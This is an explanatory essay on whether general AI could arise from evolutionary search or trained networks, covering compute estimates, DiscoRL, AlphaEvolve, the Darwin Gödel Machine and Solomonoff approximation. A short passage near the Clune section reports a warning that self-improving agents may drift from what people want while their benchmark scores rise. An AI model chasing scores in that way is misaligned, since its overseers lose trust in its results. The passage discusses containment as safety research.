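Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from energy, as Ahuja and Schmidt later did, and got about 10^45 FLOP. At Landauer's limit, 600 million years of sunlight could power about 10^54 bit erasures. Erdil's figure is much lower because he allowed for brains being far less efficient than the limit and for living things using only a small share of the energy. His estimate doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because it is an upper bound only on the computation animals could have done, and a developer would also have to compute the wind and the water.

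### Only the successes have observers

The second assumption is that another run of the same size would also produce intelligence. Its evolution on Earth is weak evidence for this. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, everyone who asks how likely this is lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because the other planets have nobody to ask.

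Philosophers disagree about what such observers should conclude. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. If the only observers who count are intelligent beings that evolved, all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, so this observation doesn't favour either possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts this assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if other evidence counted against that conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. But under the same assumption, anyone who starts out thinking there is even a slight chance that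 infinitely many observers like them exist must become certain of it. Readers who reject the assumption for this reason need evidence from biology to judge how hard intelligence is to evolve.

One source of evidence is convergent evolution, in which similar abilities evolve separately. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools too, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in separate lineages such as octopuses.

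In slides on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Shulman lists three ways to explain these animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. The step from a crow or an octopus to a person may be very hard. Or the ancestral worm may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system. Convergent evolution can't rule out the last two. Older fossil studies also suggest that the brains of land animals hardly grew relative to their bodies until the dinosaurs died out. If so, crows, elephants and people may all owe their intelligence to the same accident, and only the octopus provides clearly independent evidence.

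Timing is a second source of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. Among the successes, each of these hard locks took about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. The average time left over at the end is also about the same.

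Any hard steps in the evolution of intelligence, meaning unlikely ones such as the origin of life, had to happen while the Earth could support life. Hanson puts this period at about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, so 80% has passed. Among planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that finish at least this early is 0.8^n. That is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty, so a large number of hard steps is unlikely. The same reasoning suggests that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, six million years ago.

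Erdil estimates how much computation this adds by using a later model of Hanson's, which describes how far apart civilisations are. The model suggests that about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation in ten billion years. Running 10^20 simulations would multiply the computation by 10^20, but a single longer run needs far less. When each of n steps is unlikely, the chance of completing all of them grows with the nth power of the time. With ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long has 100^10, or 10^20, times the chance of success. The computation required therefore rises only a hundredfold, to 10^43 FLOP.

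Erdil's result depends heavily on the number of hard steps. The run would have to be about 700 times as long with seven steps and about 5 million times as long with three. The figure of one in 10^20 also comes from a model of civilisations that nobody has observed. But if most of the hard steps came before the first neurons, a developer could skip them, and the selection effect would add very little to the length of the run.

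### What a developer could skip

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and intelligence often doesn't help with that. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Shulman and Bostrom list several other ways evolution is an inefficient search for intelligence: much of selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, the same lethal mutations keep appearing, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A developer could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder.

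A developer also has electricity, so the search doesn't need to evolve a metabolism. There are more than 10^11 times as many bacteria and similar cells as insects, so a search that included the evolution of cell chemistry would be much larger. Cotra's estimate already leaves this out. Generations can also be shorter. If a one-hour test could replace a 30-year life, each candidate would take about 260,000 times less computation, although the test would miss learners that start slowly. The search could also begin with a neural network that already works.

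Shulman and Bostrom think the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP were reduced by five orders, the run would still use the world's electricity for about 17,000 years at the efficiency of today's chips. A saving of ten orders would reduce this to two months. A saving of 25 orders would leave 10^16 FLOP, or about ten seconds of work for one H100 chip. A saving that large is not credible for Cotra's figure, though it might be for a simulation that starts with much more detailed neurons.

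### A few bits per life

Selection is slow because each life provides very little information about which genes are better. If a pair of mice has eight young and two survive to breed, there are 28 possible pairs of survivors, so the outcome carries at most log₂ 28, or 4.8 bits, which is 0.6 bits per life. Much of this is noise, since an owl may catch the mouse with the better genes. A mouse may learn a great deal about where to find food, but none of this reaches its genes, and it affects selection only by changing how many young the mouse leaves.

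This gives a rough lower limit on the computation needed to find a learner by selection alone. Grok 4's training run used about as much computation as 500 human lifetimes, which at 0.6 bits each would supply 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. Finding the 80,000-bit program for training a language model would take at least 133,000 lifetimes, or about 10^29 FLOP. If the learner needed 1% of the human genome, the search would take 100 million lifetimes, or 10^32 FLOP. These figures are far below 10^41 FLOP, but they assume that no information is lost or repeated.

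Without sex, a population loses most of the improvements that selection produces. If mice reproduced asexually and one line evolved better eyes while another evolved better hearing, they couldn't combine the two, and when one line replaced the other, the losing line's improvements would disappear. Sexual reproduction can bring both improvements together in one animal. Shulman and Bostrom note that the physicist David MacKay calculated upper limits on the power of selection with and without sex.

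A developer can get more information from each test by recording a detailed score instead of only whether the program survived, or by finding out which part of the program failed. Gradient descent gets much more, since it works out a useful change for every parameter at once.

### Tierra, Avida and AutoML-Zero

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990 to see whether evolution would continue inside a computer. He supplied a simple machine language and one program of 80 instructions that copied itself with occasional errors. Programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Later programs evolved defences against them. Ray set no goal for the programs to evolve towards, and Tierra never produced anything close to a general learner.

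Avida, a similar system from 1993, can reward programs for performing logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues tested whether programs could evolve the ability to compare two strings of bits and report where they agree. The ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the comparison was rewarded. People had supplied the self-copying ancestor and, more importantly, the series of easier goals.

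In 2020, researchers at Google published AutoML-Zero, a search for learning algorithms. They supplied basic mathematical operations, small image-recognition tasks and three empty functions: one to set up the learner, one to make predictions and one to learn from the results. The search mutated good programs and discarded old ones. It found small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, along with several refinements. Finding these without being given them was impressive, but machine-learning researchers already knew all the main ideas.

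### A learning rule that no one wrote

A year later, Byrnes wrote in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people, not automated searches over algorithms, had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. He allowed for possible exceptions in meta-learning, which trains systems to learn, but as far as he knew, none had matched the best methods.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in 2020, was already a possible exception. It describes a search that found an entire update rule for reinforcement learning, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. But a new update rule isn't necessarily better than the ones people have written.

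Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) then reported in *Nature* that they had found a rule, DiscoRL, that does compete with the best. Experts normally write the formula that determines how a reinforcement learning agent's network changes after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced this formula with a second neural network, which started out random, so its updates were useless at first.

1. Hundreds of agents play different games, and all of them learn by the rule in the second network.
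2. The outer loop measures how well they perform after learning.
3. It calculates which small change to the second network would have made the agents perform better, and makes that change.
4. The agents continue learning with the improved rule.

The outer loop improves the rule by gradient descent, so this isn't an evolutionary search. It has a large population of agents, but none of them breed or mutate. People supplied the games, the agents' networks and the method for calculating the changes, and the search found the rule, including predictions that nobody had defined in advance. Some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, or how varied the agent's future actions would be.

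Oh and colleagues developed one learning rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set and tested a second rule, developed on the larger set, on three further games, including NetHack. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and training on more varied games improved the rules.

DiscoRL makes Byrnes's general statement out of date, along with his fallback claim that automatically discovered rules had not matched the best ones. The rule worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used to find it, so a search can test learners on a small scale instead of running every candidate in full. This weakens his argument that learning algorithms take too long to run to be worth searching for. DiscoRL does less to weaken his forecast about AGI, because the search still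 worked within a framework that people had written, and the result learns to play games. It is also not yet clear which kind of search works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the approaches.

### Language models that propose the mutations

A random change to a program usually breaks it. Several recent searches avoid this problem by using a large language model to propose the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a working program, which can be very simple, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other successful attempts, and prompts the model to improve it. It then runs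 the new version, scores it and adds it to the database.

This is an evolutionary search because it has a population, variation and selection, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also describes it as one. But the variation comes from a model trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics and code. Novikov and colleagues say that a few thousand proposals are enough, whereas their previous system, with smaller models, needed millions. They can use about 100 hours of computing to test each proposal. For 5,000 proposals, this comes to 500,000 hours, or about six weeks on 500 machines.

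AlphaEvolve's results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and since 1969 the best comparable method had taken 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it in about 20%. Google DeepMind (2025) says that a scheduling rule it found frees an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. None of these results is a new way to learn, although AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it uses.

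AlphaEvolve needs a program that can grade each result, so it couldn't help with Hutter's example of driving until someone had defined good driving. Even in mathematics, defining success can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

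*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a program that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine waits for a proof that a change is an improvement, but the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it. It begins with an archive containing one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent from the archive studies its failures, chooses a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents.

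After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agent had better ways to edit files, and it tried a task several times and selected the best attempt. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

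Progress soon slowed in a version of the search where the original agent made all the changes. In another version, each new agent had to build on the latest one, so a bad change made further progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a search that always discarded the lower-scoring agent would have missed it.

Eighty candidates are very few compared with the 10^30 or more creatures that have lived on Earth. The search could manage with so few because the language model had already been trained with a great deal of computation and data, so it proposed sensible changes from the start. Zhang and colleagues kept that model and the procedure for choosing parents fixed. They acknowledge that the best proprietary agents still did better on SWE-bench.

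Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how productive its descendants are as well as by its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Changing billions of parameters at random

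Evolution strategies, a method from the 1970s, change a network's parameters directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added a small random number to every parameter of each copy. They scored all the copies on a task, then moved the original's parameters towards those of the high-scoring copies and away from those of the low-scoring ones.

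The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table compares the results with the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
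| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same evolution strategies settings for every model, but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each one. Researchers had expected randomly changing so many parameters to be hopeless. Earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters.

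The method is less like natural selection than its name suggests, because no copy survives to the next round. The weighted average of the random changes works as a rough estimate of the gradient. People supplied the trained model and the task, and the search found a modest adjustment. Even if each of the thirty scores carried ten bits, a round would provide only 300 bits to adjust billions of parameters. The model could probably already do most of the necessary arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that evolution strategies could train such a model from scratch.

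### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, set out a much more ambitious plan in 2019. Most researchers try to build AGI by inventing its components one at a time and then combining them. Clune thinks there may be hundreds of components, and that making them work together could be harder than finding them. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm, an outer loop that would start simply and produce general intelligence by itself. It would search simultaneously for the network's structure, its learning algorithm and the environments in which it trains.

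Clune's main evidence is the history Sutton also cites, in which learned components replaced hand-designed ones. Evolution on Earth shows that such a process has worked at least once. Clune expects developers to use gradient descent and existing knowledge wherever they help, rather than copy evolution in full. DiscoRL is a good example of the second part of his proposal.

Byrnes replies that engineers have rarely copied nature by repeating its search. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they didn't breed aircraft over many generations. Researchers in artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place. This argument is weaker for AI than for aircraft, because a computer can test millions of programs in the time it takes to build one wing. The argument also matters less if a language model does the searching,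 since the model can use engineering knowledge to decide what to try.

Environments may be harder to generate than learners. In Avida, the difficult ability evolved only when people had rewarded the easier steps. An AI-generating algorithm would have to invent a long series of such steps, each neither too easy nor too hard, without knowing where they should lead. Zhang and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that few of the huge number of possible tasks would interest people. They suggest using language models to identify those few. That would probably reduce the search, but the result would also depend on what the models had learned from people.

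The plan could also produce a system that nobody understands or controls. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, each generation may move further from what people want while its score goes up. They ran their agents in isolation with strict time limits and kept a record of every change.

The amount of computation required remains the most serious objection. A full AI-generating algorithm would have to train many learners in many environments, and no experiment so far has searched for all three parts together from a simple start. Zhang and colleagues would like their system to rewrite the program that trains its own language model, but they left this for future work because training takes so much computation.

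## Are trained neural networks affordable versions of the ideal?

A neural network's parameters determine what it computes, so training a network is a search for a program. Gradient descent makes this search practical even for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. Some researchers, including Hutter, argue that the predictors it finds can approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. If these researchers are right, developers have already approximated part of the ideal without starting from AIXI.

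### What a gradient costs

Gradient descent needs to know, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Backpropagation works out all these slopes together. Take a network with only two parameters, which multiplies its input by w₁ = 3 and then multiplies the result by w₂ = 0.5. It turns an input of 2 into 6 and then into 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 4. Backpropagation starts from the error and works back towards the input:

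1. For each unit that the output rises, the error changes by 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
2. The output rises by 6 for each unit of w₂, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 6 = −24.
3. The output rises by 0.5 for each unit of the intermediate result, so the slope there is −4 × 0.5 = −2.
4. The intermediate result rises by 2 for each unit of w₁, so the slope for w₁ is −2 × 2 = −4.

Both parameters should rise, and w₂ matters more. The last step reuses the earlier steps' results, so the network doesn't have to run again. In a large network, millions of parameters share these intermediate results, and the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

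The obvious alternative is to raise one parameter a little, run the network again, measure the change in error, and repeat for every parameter. The table compares the two methods for a network with a billion parameters. Its figures are based on the assumption that running the network on one token (a word or part of a word) takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10^9 FLOP.

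| Task | Backpropagation | Testing parameters one by one |
|---|---|---|
| All slopes for one token | 6 × 10^9 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| One update based on a million tokens, on one H100 at top speed | 6 seconds | 63 years |
| Training on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 × 10^28 FLOP |

Training this small network by testing its parameters one by one would take 80 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Evolution strategies avoid testing each parameter separately, but they estimate the slopes only roughly. Trying out whole networks blindly would take far more computation, because even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10^9) possible networks, a number with about 300 million digits.

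Gradient descent saves computation by using only the slope at its current position, but this means it can miss a much better network elsewhere. In the game with 40 lights, a network that handles 39 of them correctly still predicts no better than a coin flip. Small changes therefore hardly affect the error, and there is almost no slope to follow. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a similar problem when they designed a training objective that rewards simple solutions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random start.

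The space of programs is restricted too. A network with 100 layers performs about 100 successive stages of computation per token, so it may not be able to carry out a calculation that needs thousands of sequential steps. A language model can get around this by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but only if training has taught it to do so usefully.

Training also isn't guaranteed to find the best program, or even a good one. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* mentions a transcript of a game between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish, where the surest way to predict the next move is to run a chess engine. The post concedes that gradient descent may never find strategies of this kind, however large the network. Levin search would eventually find them, but it would need more computation than anyone could carry out.

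### How training on many sources produces a mixture

The argument connecting trained networks to Solomonoff induction starts with which predictions give the lowest error. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and trick coins that always land heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it repeatedly and asks a network for the probability of heads before each flip, then starts again with another coin. After three heads in a row, the coin is eight times as likely to be a trick coin as a fair one, so the best prediction is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½, or 17/18. A network that minimises its average error over many coins has to output this number, although nobody has told it that there are two kinds of coin.

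If the data came from random programs instead of coins, shorter programs would come up more often, so the best predictor would be Solomonoff's, apart from limits on the programs' length and running time. The network would not have to run the programs when it makes a prediction, because training would already have done the search. AIXItl, by contrast, runs all its candidate programs again for every decision.

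In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models. A model trained on varied text has to infer the kind of document from its beginning, much as the network infers which coin produced the flips. They argue that next-token training therefore indirectly teaches a model to compress data and to infer the task from its context.

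### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with actual random programs. The programs used a tiny language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the value at the current position, jump to another instruction or print. They designed the language so that any string of instructions is a valid program. Each program could use up to 200 memory cells, run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols.

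They trained five types of network, each in three sizes. These included Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Each network trained for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

For comparison, the paper also reports results for networks trained on sequences from randomly chosen context trees. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for these sequences, and the largest Transformer and LSTM matched it. This is the paper's strongest result, because it shows that a trained network can reproduce an exact average over an enormous number of models.

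Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions for the output of random programs, so the networks can't be compared with them directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on his predictor's total loss, based on the program that printed each sequence, with its useless instructions removed. If the shortened program has 20 instructions and all seven kinds are equally likely, its probability is 7^-20, so Solomonoff's total loss is at most about 56 bits. All the networks did better than this limit on average, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose, because many other programs may print the same sequence. If Solomonoff's actual loss were 30 bits, a network with a loss of 50 would beat the limit but still be far from the ideal.

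Training on random programs also helped with other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the Transformers' accuracy rose only slightly. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those used in training, the Transformers did badly. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this weakness, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee" that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

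Most random programs also print nothing that anyone would want to predict. One could produce a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare, but this would almost never happen. Choosing the programs less evenly gave 137 times as many interesting ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture stays universal as long as every program still has some chance of being chosen. Language models avoid the problem by training on text that people wrote, which is already about things people care about, but then the mixture is no longer over random programs.

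### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can compress files. A symbol that the predictor gave a probability of ½ takes one bit to store, and a symbol that it gave a probability of 1/1024 takes ten. The predictor's total loss, measured in bits, is the size of the compressed file. Hutter sponsors a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia as far as possible with limited computing power, on the theory that better compression requires more intelligence.

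*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural network methods lead two contests, the Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark. One of these methods, NNCP, trains its network on the file while compressing it, without using any other text. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), inspired by the Hutter Prize, tries to solve visual puzzles by approximating the best possible compressor with a network that has no earlier training.

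Large pretrained models look less impressive as compressors if their size counts. A model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes, sixteen times as much as the prize's file. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that such models do worse than ordinary compression programs once their parameters are included. They therefore trained small models on 165 gigabytes of raw data to look for a better balance between model size and compression. They found that even small models could handle several types of data, but generally did poorly on types they had not trained on. A universal predictor, by contrast, would cope with a new type of data after a limited number of errors.

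How much the model's size matters depends on the use. Someone who sends a single file compressed with the model has to send the model as well, but a company that answers a billion questions with the same model can divide its size among all of them. The size matters for a claim about Solomonoff's predictor, because the predictor gives each explanation a weight that decreases with its full length.

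### Does "approximates" mean anything?

*Understanding is Compression* (2024) says that large models make it possible to "bypass the uncomputable Solomonoff priors". *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the claim more precise. A language model, a decoder and a compressed file together form a program that prints the original file, so they are one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. When training lowers the model's loss, the compressed file gets shorter and the program gets more weight.

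In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept this construction but object that the packages are only part of the sum. Concluding that the model predicts as Solomonoff would requires assuming that they make up nearly all of it. The first million digits of pi show how large the rest can be. A program of a few hundred bytes can print them, but a model that can't calculate pi and gives each digit a probability of one tenth needs 3.3 million bits to store them. The model's package belongs in the sum, but so does the package of a model that has learned nothing, so every predictor approximates Solomonoff's in this weak sense.

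Zenil and colleagues also argue that low loss can't establish the link between trained networks and Solomonoff prediction. The loss is lowest when a model reproduces the distribution of its training data, whatever that is, and the formula doesn't give shorter programs more weight. If researchers train on random programs, the preference for short ones comes from the data. A network might still learn such a preference in some other way, but researchers would have to show this separately. Good compression is consistent with Solomonoff prediction, but it isn't evidence that a model does it.

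One experiment tested 26 language models with up to 35 billion parameters on digits printed by a collection of about 178,000 small programs. It compared them with the counting rule that context tree weighting uses at each branch, which predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared. A mixture that gives this rule a tenth of its weight always assigns the data at least a tenth of the probability the rule does, so its loss never exceeds the rule's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model had a higher loss than the rule, and the gap ranged from 4.5 bits for the best model to 128 for the worst, with a median of 36.5. On longer strings of 256 digits, the three closest models levelled off at a gap of 7 to 13 bits, while the gap kept growing for others.

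Most of these models predicted simple patterns of digits worse than a rule that only counts. But the models are small by current standards, and they did worse partly because they gave probability to things other than digits, which is reasonable for a model of ordinary text. Zenil and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that only predict text. They regard systems that build and test explicit programs as better candidates, and they include the newest frontier systems in that group.

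Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that "approximates" can have a stronger meaning. Let η be the predictor's extra loss in bits relative to the ideal mixture, averaged over all sources weighted by their prior. They prove that the extra squared error, averaged the same way, is at most about 0.7 η. For a single source whose shortest program has K bits, the only guarantee is of order K + η × 2^K, and they prove that no better one is possible in general.

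Their proof uses a predictor that is perfect except in one rare situation. Suppose a certain opening sequence has a chance of one in a billion, and that after it the predictor guesses at random for a million bits. The average extra loss is at most a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. But anyone who meets a source that always starts with this opening gets a million useless predictions. A program of about 30 bits is enough to describe such a source, and Solomonoff's predictor would have made a total squared error of only about 21 on it, plus a constant. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and say that they checked all of them.)

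This also explains how a network could be close to the ideal on average and still fail on every good cipher. The pseudorandom generator with a 1,256-bit program has a prior weight of about 2^-1256, so failing on it adds almost nothing to the average error.

Li and Teng's theorem for unfamiliar tasks is of more practical use. If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data, the guarantee for that family contains the term 1,000 η. If developers raise the family's share to a tenth, the factor falls from 1,000 to 10. This is a reason to collect or generate extra data for important but rare tasks. The theorem also covers a change of programming language. If programs in two languages differ in length by up to ten bits, the factor can reach 4^10, or about a million.

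Calling a network "approximate" therefore puts a bound on its error once someone specifies the ideal mixture and measures how far the network's predictions are from it. Grau-Moya and colleagues did both for context trees, but only specified the mixture for their random programs. Nobody has done either for a commercial language model, so calling one an approximate Solomonoff predictor says little more than that it predicts well.

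### How general trained networks were by 2026

Whether trained networks can become AGI is a separate question, since people are generally intelligent without coming close to Solomonoff's predictor.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short.

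ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in an unfamiliar interactive environment. People can solve all the environments. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference comes from the software around the model, so the higher score measures the model and software together. Even the lower score shows that such systems can handle situations unlike those in their training data.

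Reliability on long tasks is lower than these figures suggest. A 16-hour horizon means that half the attempts at 16-hour tasks fail. If failures were equally likely in every hour, the same system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes, and its chance of getting through a 2,000-hour working year without a failure would be 2^-125. This calculation is too pessimistic because real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they still need human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers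 who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

### Byrnes's prediction

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicted that language models would never reach AGI, even with data other than text, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and better software around them. His test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people do this without help from anything more intelligent than themselves.

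Byrnes states the prediction as a belief and doesn't argue for it in full. He thinks the weakness of language models is that they get nearly all of their ability from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way beyond it. Children, by contrast, can create what nobody has shown them. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language developed a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes says that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start to produce any.

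That comparison counts against imitation more than against trained networks. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel used gradient descent to train simulated agents that had to cooperate to reach their goals. The agents had no examples of language to copy, but they developed a simple code, far short of a full language, in which they combined symbols to express instructions.

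Byrnes's other reason concerns how a system learns new skills. A person gets much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project first. He thinks many people who expect language models to become AGI imagine such a project for every new job, with AIs doing the research. In his view, a real AGI would not need these projects, because one design would learn each job by doing it, as people do.

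He expects that design to need about a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of PaLM's training computation is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of Grok 4's. He guesses that training to adult level might take a couple of weeks, and two H100 chips at top speed could do about that much computation in that time. He argues that existing measurements of how performance grows with computation don't contradict his estimate, because they apply to particular kinds of network. LSTMs and Transformers already have different curves, and a new kind of learner would have its own. This argument leaves his figure possible, but the evidence for it has to come from estimates of the brain's computation.

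### The case for scaling and added training

People who expect today's approach to be enough can point out that less and less of the training is imitation. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a model for correct answers even if no person ever wrote anything similar. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying matrices that was better than any comparable published one, so a language model combined with an automatic test can go beyond its training text. But nobody has an automatic test for a good business decision, or at least not one that gives a result within a few days.

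They can also reply that doing research on how to learn a job may be the same as learning it. If a system notices that it is bad at running a restaurant, builds a simulation, practises in it and improves, it has learned the job. A person would have learned differently, but that makes no difference to the customers. This works only if the system can build a realistic simulation or find enough data without using too many resources, whereas a person needs neither the simulation nor the data.

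Their main evidence is the record so far. "10 quick takes about AGI" notes that even people who expected abstract reasoning to be easy to build thought someone would have to understand how it works. Gradient descent on text then produced weak forms of it as a side effect. Since then, time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours without a new kind of learner. The trend doesn't prove that this growth will continue, but it puts the burden on Byrnes to say where it will stop, and his company test only sets a point far beyond current systems.

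A third possibility is that language models won't become AGI themselves but will discover the learner that does. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. If he is wrong about that but right about the learner, the computation used by language models would have gone into finding it, and the final design might still run on a single graphics card.

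### What would favour each side

The company test is too slow and too dependent on luck to be the only one. A better early sign would be a system that takes on a job invented after its training ended, improves at it for several weeks, and remembers what it learned, without an engineer collecting data or adjusting the software. Success across many unrelated jobs would count strongly against Byrnes's view. His view would gain support if every new job still required its own data set and months of engineering, even as models grew.

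It would also help to measure the length of task that systems complete 99% of the time. If that length grows as fast as the length they complete half the time, more training will probably fix the remaining failures. If it stays at a few minutes while the 50% length reaches weeks, people have some way of noticing and correcting their own errors that the systems lack.

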